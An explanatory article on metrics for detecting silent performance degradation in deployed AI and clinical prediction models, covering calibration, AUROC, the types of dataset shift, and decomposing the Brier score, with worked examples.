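# Which performance metrics reveal silent degradation in deployed AI systems

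## Calibration, discrimination and the ways data change over time

Silent degradation is a loss of performance in a deployed AI system that triggers no error, outage or alert. The system still answers every request at its usual speed and in its usual format, but its answers, or the probabilities it attaches to them, are less accurate than when its operators tested it. Hospitals encountered the problem early because they used statistical models to predict deaths and complications well before the current generation of AI, and most of the long-run evidence comes from them. Companies that run large language models now face it too.

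Degradation is silent because servers automatically log crashes and delays but not wrong answers. Identifying a wrong answer requires an outcome label, a record of the correct answer, which arrives later than the prediction or not at all.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its coding tool, Claude Code, between 4 March and 16 April 2026. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Quality fell. The bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. User complaints led to the fixes. In this case the company had changed the system itself, whereas most of what follows concerns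 systems that stay the same while the world around them changes.

Metrics used in place of outcome labels can mislead. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) followed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, through dialogues of 100 turns. The consistency score for its replies eventually fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but long after the model had lost most of its accuracy. Between turns 6 and 15 the score rose because the failing model's replies had become more alike, so an alarm triggered by a drop in consistency would not have gone off during those turns.

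### Ten appointments

Suppose a clinic has a system that estimates the probability that a patient will miss each booked appointment. The table lists ten appointments and what happened. The last two columns show each prediction with its odds doubled or halved. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event, so a prediction of 0.80 has odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. Doubling the odds to 8 raises the probability to 8/9, or 0.89.

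| Patient | Predicted probability | Missed? | Odds doubled | Odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | no | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.10 | no | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.15 | no | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.20 | no | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| E | 0.25 | yes | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| F | 0.35 | no | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| G | 0.55 | yes | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| H | 0.65 | no | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| I | 0.80 | yes | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| J | 0.90 | yes | 0.95 | 0.82 |

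If a probability of 0.50 or more counts as "will miss", the original predictions are right for eight of the ten patients, an accuracy of 80%. The two errors are predicting that H will miss and that E will not.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which can be calculated by counting pairs. Four patients missed their appointment and six came, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs with one patient from each group. Of the four who missed, I and J score higher than all six who came, G scores higher than five of them and E higher than four. So 21 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. Perfect ordering gives 1 and random ordering gives 0.5. Medical papers often call the AUROC the c-statistic.

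Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecast, where roughly 70% of the days with a 70% chance of rain should turn out rainy. The quickest check is the O:E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. The ten predictions add up to 4.0 and four patients stayed away, so the ratio is 1.00. A ratio below 1 means that the system overestimates risk, and a ratio above 1 means that it underestimates risk.

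Errors in opposite directions can cancel in that ratio. The expected calibration error, or ECE, catches some of them by sorting predictions into bins and measuring the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. With two bins split at 0.50, the six low predictions average 0.183, and one of those six patients (0.167) missed. The four high predictions average 0.725, and three of those four (0.75) missed. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.017 + 0.4 × 0.025, or about 0.02, though different bins would give a different figure. For systems that choose among several answers, the version Pavlovic describes compares the system's confidence, which is the probability it gives that its chosen answer is correct, with how often that answer is correct.

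Now the altered columns, with the same ten outcomes:

| Measure | Original | Odds doubled | Odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.50 | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Doubling or halving everyone's odds does not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the patients. The O:E ratio changes immediately, because the predictions now imply 5.1 missed appointments with doubled odds, or 3.0 with halved odds, when four took place. Accuracy does not reliably reveal the change. With halved odds it is still 80%, because the system overlooks two missed appointments instead of one but no longer raises a false alarm for H.

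*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at very high risk appear safe, but would leave the AUROC unchanged.

### Log-odds, intercept and slope

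The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), is the log-odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the log-odds of every prediction, large or small, which makes this a convenient scale for describing how a whole set of predictions has gone wrong. Analysts fit a line on it, using the recorded outcomes:

log-odds of the event = a + b × predicted log-odds

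When b is fixed at 1, the fitted a is the calibration intercept, the overall shift that would bring the predictions into line with the outcomes. An intercept below 0 means the predictions are too high, and one above 0 means they are too low. When b is fitted as well, it is the calibration slope, which shows how much the predictions need to be stretched or compressed. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme (too close to 0 and 1), and one above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

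For the ten appointments, the intercept is 0 with the original predictions, −0.69 when the odds are doubled and +0.69 when they are halved. The slope is the same in all three columns because doubling or halving the odds shifts every log-odds value by the same amount, which leaves their spread unchanged. If a system instead doubled its log-odds, it would turn 0.80 into 0.94 and 0.20 into 0.06. Its slope would halve, but its AUROC would stay the same.

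These faults can occur separately in real models. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women recruited after the model was developed, it discriminated very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, and its slope of 0.93 was about right. But its intercept was 0.81 and its O:E ratio was 1.23, meaning that 23% more tumours were malignant than the model predicted.

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, found the opposite pattern in a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, which they tested on 38,642 patients. Its O:E ratio was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1, but its slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated risk for patients with predicted risks above 0.2. Anyone who tracked only the O:E ratio would have missed this. Even the intercept and slope together can miss a bend in the middle of the calibration curve, so statisticians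 distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration.

### When a probability leads to an action

This matters because many systems act whenever the predicted probability passes a fixed threshold, so their decisions depend on the probability itself. It would matter little if people used predictions only to rank cases. A clinic that can make only five reminder calls, and phones the five highest-ranked patients, would phone the same five under all three sets of predictions.

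Suppose the clinic phones every patient with a predicted probability of 0.30 or above. It calls five patients on the original predictions, seven if the odds have doubled and four if they have halved. The threshold also reflects how the clinic weighs harm against benefit. A threshold of t makes sense if the harm of acting needlessly, divided by the benefit of acting when needed, equals t / (1 − t). At 0.30 that ratio is 3/7, so the clinic accepts up to seven wasted calls for every three useful ones. If the system's odds are twice too high, a reported 0.30 is really 0.18, and at the margin the clinic makes 14 wasted calls for every three useful ones. That is twice as many wasted calls per useful one as the clinic had accepted, and the system's AUROC does not reveal the problem.

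*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A buyer who chose by AUROC would have picked NICE Framingham, which selects nearly twice as many men.

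The range of predicted risks in which a model is miscalibrated also matters. The heart-attack model that Riley and colleagues tested was miscalibrated mainly at high risks, where doctors would consider the patient in danger anyway. Its calibration was very good at predicted risks between 0.05 and 0.10, where the prediction might change a decision, and they judged it could still be useful.

### Three ways the data can change

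Temporal shift is any change over time in the data a deployed system receives. It differs from a change of setting, such as a move to another hospital, although both can harm a model's performance in similar ways. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* makes the same distinction. This matters when weighing evidence, because a model's failure in a new hospital shows that it transfers poorly to that setting, not necessarily that its performance declines over time.

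The inputs a system sees, x, and the outcome, y, have a joint distribution. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which part of that distribution changes and which part stays the same.

Label shift is a change in the base rate P(y), the share of cases in which the event happens, while cases of each outcome look the same as before. More people in a waiting room have flu in January than in October, but flu produces the same symptoms in both months. A language model that flags fraudulent messages faces label shift when a wave of fraud triples their share but leaves their wording unchanged. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* points out that Bayes' rule is enough to correct the predictions if the new base rate is known. If the odds of flu across the waiting room halve by spring, the correct odds for each patient halve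 too, and a system that still gives its winter probabilities puts every patient's odds at twice the correct value.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, P(x), while the outcome probability for each input stays the same. For example, a lender that used to serve salaried workers starts to attract students, but each kind of borrower repays as reliably as before. The inputs to language models change constantly. According to PPC Land's account of Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on the Claude.ai website between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because of school holidays and partly because an advertising campaign had brought in casual users. Some changes are seasonal, such as the surge of tax questions around filing deadlines that Anthropic's June 2026 report found. These figures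 establish a change in inputs but not pure covariate shift, which would also require the model's chance of answering each kind of question correctly to stay the same.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as examples. The same description of a patient can receive a different label after the criteria change.

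A table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that label shift also changes P(y | x). This change follows a regular pattern that a single adjustment can correct, whereas the changes caused by concept shift do not.

Authors use these terms loosely, and many write "drift" for "shift". *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) found that researchers define the same terms in different ways. A single event can also involve more than one kind of change. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* classifies the COVID-19 pandemic as concept drift, but part of what it describes is a change in the mix of inputs, as patients with milder cases stayed away and sicker patients filled the wards.

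Vietnam's provincial reform is an unusually clear example of concept shift for language models. On 1 July 2025, the country cut its 63 provinces to 34, so the same question about which province an address belongs to had a different correct answer overnight. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models such questions. At least 20 had knowledge of the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding a date after the reform to the question raised that share to as much as 100% for some models, which already had information about the new provinces but had been answering with the old ones.

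A user who gets an outdated answer sees nothing wrong with it, and the model's confidence may not help either. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models about heads of government, team coaches, company owners and chairs of organisations. They checked whether existing signals of uncertainty, correctness and consistency could identify the facts that had changed since the models' training data ended. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

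## Why calibration usually fails before discrimination, and when it does not

Doubling or halving the odds of all ten appointments left the AUROC at 0.875. Many changes that affect a deployed system over time are similar. They raise or lower most risks together and leave the order of the cases largely intact, so calibration fails while discrimination holds. Other changes damage discrimination but not calibration, or damage both at once, so which fails first depends on what has changed.

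### Changes that leave the AUROC the same

Draw one case at random from those where the event happened and call its score S₁. Draw another from those where it did not and call its score S₀. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, writes the AUROC as

AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

so a tied pair counts as half. Now replace every score s with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger s always gives a larger g(s). Then g(S₁) is greater than g(S₀) exactly when S₁ is greater than S₀, and the two are equal exactly when S₁ and S₀ are equal. Every pair contributes what it did before, so the AUROC is the same. The proof puts no limit on the size of the change.

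The word "strictly" matters because a function that gives different scores the same value creates ties. Suppose the clinic's software doubled each patient's probability instead of the odds and capped the result at 1. Patients G, H, I and J would all get a probability of 1, and the system could no longer rank I and J above H, who kept the appointment. The AUROC would fall from 21/24 to 20.5/24, or 0.854.

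According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the AUROC measures how well an ideally calibrated version of the system would perform, whatever probabilities the real one reports. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing correction therefore cannot change the AUROC. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that Meta uses to check stand-in measurements, accordingly offers recalibration as the remedy for miscalibrated probabilities, but no remedy for poor discrimination short of retraining or replacing the model.

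### When the base rate changes

Bayes' rule has a simple form in odds. For a case with inputs x,

odds of the event given x = overall odds of the event × P(x | event) / P(x | no event)

Under label shift, cases of each outcome look the same as before, so the fraction on the right stays the same for every x. Only the overall odds change. If the base rate moves from π to π′, taking logarithms gives

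change in true log-odds = logit(π′) − logit(π)

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. Every case moves by the same amount. If the base rate falls from 10% to 6%, the change is −2.752 − (−2.197), or about −0.554, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.574. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. The correct odds are now 0.144, which is a risk of 12.6%.

Lenders often use this correction to adjust their estimates of default, and Tasche notes that statisticians knew a special case of it by 1979.

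Label shift changes neither the distribution of scores among cases with the event nor the distribution among cases without it. The AUROC depends only on these two distributions, so it stays exactly the same. Tasche proves this, as does van Amsterdam (2024) in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. An AUROC calculated from a sample will still vary by chance.

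Take a hospital model that sorts 30,000 patients into three groups and is perfectly calibrated at first.

| Group | Predicted risk | Patients before | Events before | Patients after | Events after | True risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 22,500 | 900 | 23,100 | 540 | 2.3% |
| Medium | 20% | 4,500 | 900 | 4,300 | 540 | 12.6% |
| High | 40% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 2,600 | 720 | 27.7% |
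| All | | 30,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 1,800 | 6.0% |

Before and after the shift, 30% of the events come from the low group, 30% from the medium group and 40% from the high group. The shares among patients without the event are also unchanged, and the AUROC is 0.767 both times. But the predictions now add up to 2,824 expected events when only 1,800 happen, an O:E ratio of 0.64.

The ratio is higher than the 0.60 that a 40% fall in the base rate would produce alone, because the mean prediction also fell, from 10.0% to 9.4%. It fell because patients who go on to have the event tend to have high predicted risks, and there are now fewer of them. Through the model's inputs, its predictions therefore reflect a small part of the change in the base rate, but far too little to keep it calibrated.

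Results from lending are similar. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) compared three types of credit-risk model in their original setting and after a shift in time. After the shift, the AUROC was 0.007 to 0.017 higher, but the ECE was between 0.071 and 0.081. Recalibration removed 64% to 93% of that error, which, according to the study, is consistent with a change in the base rate and in the scale of the probabilities. A low calibration slope after a shift does not by itself show deterioration. The random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, had a slope of 0.64 after the shift, but its slope was about 0.58 in the original setting.

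### When risk falls for everyone

A better treatment can lower the base rate by causing concept shift rather than label shift. The same kinds of patient arrive in the same proportions, but each has a lower risk than before.

Suppose the odds of an event are multiplied by 0.574 for all 30,000 original patients. The groups keep their original sizes, and their true risks become 2.3%, 12.6% and 27.7%, as in the table. The model predicts 3,000 events but only about 1,922 happen, so it predicts 56% too many and the O:E ratio is again 0.64. The AUROC rises slightly, from 0.767 to 0.773, because the high-risk group now accounts for 43% of events instead of 40%. The order of the true risks has not changed, so no other ranking of these groups would give a higher AUROC. A team that watched only the AUROC would see a small improvement and miss the overprediction.

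The mean prediction helps distinguish the two situations. It fell to 9.4% under label shift but stays at 10.0% here. Under label shift, the new mix of inputs combines the old cases with the event and the old cases without it, in proportions set by the new base rate. If the base rate has dropped but the mix of inputs looks unchanged, label shift is not the explanation. In this example, subtracting 0.554 from every predicted log-odds repairs the model in both situations.

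### Why small ranking errors cost little

Real changes seldom move every risk by the same factor. A new drug helps some patients more than others, and the old ranking is then no longer quite right. The cost to the AUROC is usually small, for a reason that Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, make exact. They show that no score ranks cases better than the true risk does, and they give a formula for what any other score loses. Write r(X) for the true risk of a random case X, r(X′) for that of a second case, and p for the base rate. Then

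AUROC of true risk − AUROC of score = E[ |r(X) − r(X′)| × 1(wrong order) ] / (2p(1 − p))

where E is the average over all pairs and 1(wrong order) equals 1 if the score puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A misordered pair costs the difference between the two true risks. Swapping patients with risks of 12% and 13% costs almost nothing, because the patient with the lower risk is nearly as likely to be the one who has the event.

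For example, suppose a new treatment goes first to the hospital's high-risk group, whose true risk falls from 40% to 25%, while delays elsewhere raise the medium group's risk from 20% to 30%. The model still ranks the high group above the medium group, which is now wrong. If two patients are drawn at random, there is a 3% chance of getting one from each of these groups and an 18% chance that exactly one of the two has the outcome. The two groups' risks differ by 0.05, so the wrong ranking lowers AUROC by 0.03 × 0.05 / 0.18, or about 0.008, from the best possible 0.754 to 0.746.

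Now suppose that each score is a probability within ε of the true risk. The score can misorder two cases only if their true risks differ by at most 2ε. If risks are spread smoothly across the population, the share of pairs this close together is roughly proportional to ε. Each misordered pair adds at most 2ε to the loss in discrimination, so the total loss is of the order of ε², and an error one-tenth as large causes about one-hundredth of the loss. But if every prediction is too high by ε, so is the mean prediction, and the O:E ratio changes by an amount roughly proportional to ε.

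The next table compares two kinds of error. The AUROC column uses a formula for normally distributed predictors from Michael's *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values*. It describes a model that gives too much weight to one of two independent, equally informative predictors. The best possible AUROC with these predictors is 0.80. The O:E column describes the hospital model when everyone's predicted odds are too high by the same percentage.

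| Size of error | AUROC, one weight too large | O:E ratio, all odds too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8000 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.7997 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.7990 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.7954 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 0.7877 | 0.61 |

When the error rises from 10% to 20%, the AUROC loss nearly quadruples, while the O:E error slightly less than doubles. Even a weight twice its correct value lowers AUROC by only 0.012, a difference that many monitoring teams would attribute to chance.

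Medical statisticians found the same flatness while studying how to tell whether a new predictor improves a model. By Michael's account, researchers found around 2011 that the standard test for comparing two AUROCs could give a non-significant result for a marker they knew to be informative. Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2017), in *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve*, showed that the test assumes a normal distribution, which does not hold when the new predictor adds nothing. At the weights that maximise the AUROC, its first derivative is zero, so the lowest-order term left is quadratic.

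A clinical example shows that AUROC can depend little on a useful predictor. Among 206 patients with cystic lesions of the pancreas, recent weight loss was associated with high-risk lesions (p = 0.006). Adding it to a model with three other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.813.

### Limits of the argument

Discrimination is insensitive to small changes in a model's weights only when the weights are near their ideal values. Michael notes that the derivative is zero for a correctly specified logistic regression but may not be for a misspecified model, and most deployed models are misspecified to some degree. In the example with two predictors, increasing the weight by 10% from its ideal value lowers discrimination by 0.0003. If the weight is already double its ideal value, a further 10% increase lowers discrimination by 0.003, ten times as much. A model that ranked poorly to begin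 with is therefore less protected against losing discrimination.

The argument also assumes that risks are spread smoothly, and the guarantee without this assumption is much weaker. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) uses a bound in which the AUROC loss is at most the average error in the probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. With a base rate of 10%, an average error of one percentage point could in principle lower AUROC by as much as 0.11.

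The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio changes in proportion to a system's errors only when those errors share a direction. Random errors, too high for some patients and too low for others, largely cancel in the total. Random noise in the predicted log-odds also lowers the calibration slope, but only in proportion to the square of the noise, so calibration does not start to fail earlier than discrimination when errors are random.

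A more serious limit concerns what the argument bounds. It compares the model with the best possible ranking in the new population, and the best possible AUROC can itself change. Clémençon and colleagues' results imply that

best possible AUROC = ½ + E|r(X) − r(X′)| / (4p(1 − p))

so the ceiling depends on how widely the true risks are spread. If all predictors become less informative together, the true risks move closer to one another and the ceiling drops, even though the old ranking remains the best available.

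In the hospital example, suppose every predictor's effect on the log-odds shrinks by 30% while the base rate stays at 10%. The true risks of the three groups become 5.8%, 17.7% and 30.0%. The AUROC falls from 0.767 to 0.686 and the calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.70 at the same time, while the O:E ratio stays at 1.00. The model's ranking still matches the best possible ranking, so the second-order argument is still correct, but users still get worse discrimination than before.

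van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, use this link between slope and discrimination to estimate AUROC at hospitals with few patients. They fitted a model of death after traumatic brain injury to patients in Europe and applied it to 3,135 patients elsewhere. From the model's own predictions they expected an AUROC of 0.83. The fitted calibration line had a slope of 0.90 and an intercept of 1.44, and after adjusting for both they expected 0.78.

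The highest AUROC a model can reach may also rise and hide a loss. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) took a similar brain-injury model, developed in one trial with an AUROC of 0.71, and tested it in 14 other studies. In one of these, HIT II, the AUROC was 0.69, only 0.02 lower. But the patients in HIT II were more varied and so should have been easier to rank. Refitting the same predictors gave an AUROC of 0.73, and the expected value would have been 0.77 if the original weights had been right.

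In one of their simulations, the two effects cancel completely. A predictor's effect weakened by a third while its spread among patients grew by half, and the AUROC was 0.92 before and after. With correct weights it would have been 0.96. The calibration slope would be about 0.67, so checking it would have revealed a change that did not show in the AUROC.

### When discrimination falls and calibration holds

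Covariate shift reverses the usual order, so discrimination fails first. Suppose the hospital's 3,000 high-risk patients start going to a specialist centre. The remaining patients have the same risks as before, so calibration is still perfect, with 1,800 events predicted among them and 1,800 observed. But the AUROC falls from 0.767 to 0.679 because the patients who were easiest to tell apart from the rest have gone.

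The base rate also falls, from 10% to 6.7%, which is close to the 6% in the label-shift example, where the AUROC stayed the same and calibration failed. An operator therefore can't tell from a falling base rate alone which metric to worry about.

van Amsterdam proves the general result. A model that gives the correct probability for every input stays perfectly calibrated when the mix of inputs changes, provided the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones. The condition of correct probabilities is demanding. The heart-attack model that Riley and colleagues tested overestimated risks above 0.2, so an influx of high-risk patients would lower its O:E ratio even if nothing else changed.

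*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tested risk predictions in a large cohort at successive points after follow-up began. The c-statistic fell from 0.863 to 0.838 in women and from 0.845 to 0.814 in men. Calibration worsened only slightly, with the average gap between predicted and observed risk among men rising from 0.001 after one year to 0.003 after four. According to the study, this was probably because people at higher risk had their events early and left the group, and the healthier people who remained were harder to tell apart.

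The spread of risks can also narrow when the correlation between predictors changes. In the hypothetical populations of *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, raising the correlation between two predictors from −0.1 to 0.2 lowered the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.770, although each predictor's average and spread stayed the same. A dashboard that tracked each predictor separately would have shown no change.

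Nieboer and colleagues recommend checking whether a fall in AUROC reflects a narrower mix of cases or a worse model by calculating the AUROC that the model would have if its predicted probabilities were correct. An analyst simulates outcomes many times, using the model's current predictions as the probabilities, and averages the resulting AUROCs. In one of their simulations, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 because patients had become more alike, and this benchmark fell to between 0.88 and 0.89. The model had not become worse, so retraining it would not have helped.

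### When both fail together

A broken input usually damages calibration and discrimination at once. Suppose a faulty laboratory feed makes half of the hospital's high-risk patients look normal, so the model gives them a risk of 4%. It now predicts 2,460 events when 3,000 happen, an O:E ratio of 1.22, and its AUROC drops to 0.675. Recalibration could raise the lowest prediction from 4% to 6.25%, the average risk of the patients who receive it. But 1,500 patients with a true risk of 40% would still get the same prediction as 22,500 with a true risk of 4%.

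Changes in the relative importance of predictors can do similar damage. Nieboer and colleagues judged that incorrect predictor weights had substantially affected the AUROC in 8 of their 14 brain-injury studies. These changes were between settings, so they do not show how often weights become incorrect over time in one hospital.

### Which order to expect

van Amsterdam argues that the direction of cause and effect determines which metric will hold. Diagnosis usually works backwards from effects to causes, because the disease produces the symptoms that the model takes as inputs. A new mix of patients then means a different share with the disease, which is label shift, and discrimination holds. Prognosis usually works forwards, from causes such as age and cholesterol to a later heart attack. A new mix of patients then means different inputs, which is covariate shift, and calibration holds.

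He tested part of this theory on 1,170 published validation studies of heart-disease models. Under the theory, AUROC should vary more between studies for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, and the variance of its relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models. But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data contained no measure of calibration, so he could not test the other half of the theory. Many real models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs.

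The theory implies that stable calibration and discrimination are weak evidence of a robust model, because the population may simply not have changed. The evidence is stronger when one metric changes as the theory predicts and the other stays stable.

Prognostic models in hospitals have often lost calibration while their discrimination held. This does not contradict the theory, which covers only changes in the mix of patients, because much else changes in a hospital over several years. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites seven models of acute kidney injury that followed this pattern over nine years, and attributes it to changes in event rates and in the relationship between predictors and outcomes. Calibration usually fails first, then, because such changes are common, and it may not fail first in a system whose users or inputs change faster than its base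 rate. Sampling noise is a separate reason why operators may notice a calibration change first.

The table below collects the hospital examples. Each metric stays at its starting value in at least one row where something has changed. When high-risk patients leave, only the AUROC changes, even though the model's probabilities are still correct.

| What changes | Kind of shift | AUROC | O:E ratio | Calibration slope |
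|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.767 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Base rate falls from 10% to 6% | Label shift | 0.767 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Everyone's odds fall by 43% | Concept shift | 0.773 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| All predictors weaken by 30% | Concept shift | 0.686 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Medium and high groups change places | Concept shift | 0.746 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| High-risk patients go elsewhere | Covariate shift | 0.679 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
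| Half of high-risk patients look low-risk | Broken input | 0.675 | 1.22 | 0.79 |

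## Choosing a score that shows which part of performance has changed

In the hospital examples, the AUROC, the O:E ratio and the calibration slope each failed to detect at least one kind of change. Many teams therefore look for one score that covers both calibration and discrimination. Most choose the Brier score, which covers both but also depends on the base rate. For a rare event, it can improve while the predictions get worse. Splitting the score into parts avoids this problem.

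### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a predicted probability x and an outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) into a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting it. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

The Brier score of one prediction is (x − y)². If the true probability is p, its expected value is

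p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (x − p)² is zero only when x = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If the true risk is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.16 for an honest forecast and 0.17 for a forecast of 30%. For the ten clinic appointments, the average Brier score is 0.144 with the original predictions, 0.157 with the odds doubled and 0.156 with the odds halved.

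The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it does not. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalises confident errors far more. When an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.01%, the Brier penalty is just under 1, but the log penalty doubles to 9.2. After a forecast of zero, the log penalty is infinite.

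The choice between the Brier score and the log score can change which of two systems looks better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared solar flare forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency and Trinity College Dublin. The Korean agency had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log score was infinite. Teams usually avoid infinite values by keeping predictions slightly away from 0 and 1. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, used a margin of one in a million, which caps the penalty for each prediction at 13.8. A single error with that penalty in 1,000 predictions still adds 0.014 to the average, so changing the margin can change the log score even if the model stays the same.

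Several popular measures are not proper. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures and found that accuracy and the F1 score are improper at most thresholds doctors would use. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that have the event with the share of events that the system flags. When they recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, every strictly proper measure improved, but most of the improper summary measures of classification, including F1, became markedly worse, so a team relying on F1 would have rejected the recalibration.

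### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Put all cases with the same forecast f into one group, and let o be the observed frequency of the event in that group. The formula for the expected Brier score also applies inside a group, with o in place of p, so the group's average score is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Let b be the base rate. The average of o(1 − o) over all cases equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)², because the total variation in outcomes is the variation within groups plus the variation between them. Therefore

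Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much the groups' event frequencies differ from the base rate, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when the event happens half the time, and near zero when the event is very rare or almost certain.

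*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) extends the decomposition to every proper scoring rule and shows which part of the score each repair can reduce. Suppose half of all cases have a risk of 90%, half have a risk of 10%, and a model predicts 50% for every case. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from information in the inputs that the model does not use, and 0.09 would remain even if the model used all of that information. Recalibration reduces only the reliability term, which is already zero here. The team needs a different model to remove the 0.16 and better inputs to get below 0.09.

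A better Brier score can hide worse ranking. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) tests a method for estimating, partway through a language model's reasoning, whether its final answer will be correct. The version that used only a numerical score had a better Brier score than a moving average in all nine settings, but in eight of them its AUROC, which measures ranking, was lower than that of the best simple baseline, by as much as 0.107.

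### When the Brier score improves and the predictions get worse

If a system gives every case a 10% risk and the base rate falls from 10% to 5%, the system will still predict 10%, which is now twice the true risk.

| Measure | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0500 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0900 | 0.0475 |
| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.215 |
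| Brier skill score | 0 | −0.05 |
| Log skill score | 0 | −0.08 |

The Brier score falls by 44% and log loss by 34%, so a dashboard that plots either would show a large improvement. The overestimate adds 0.0025 to the Brier score, but the event's lower frequency reduces the uncertainty term by 0.0425, 17 times as much.

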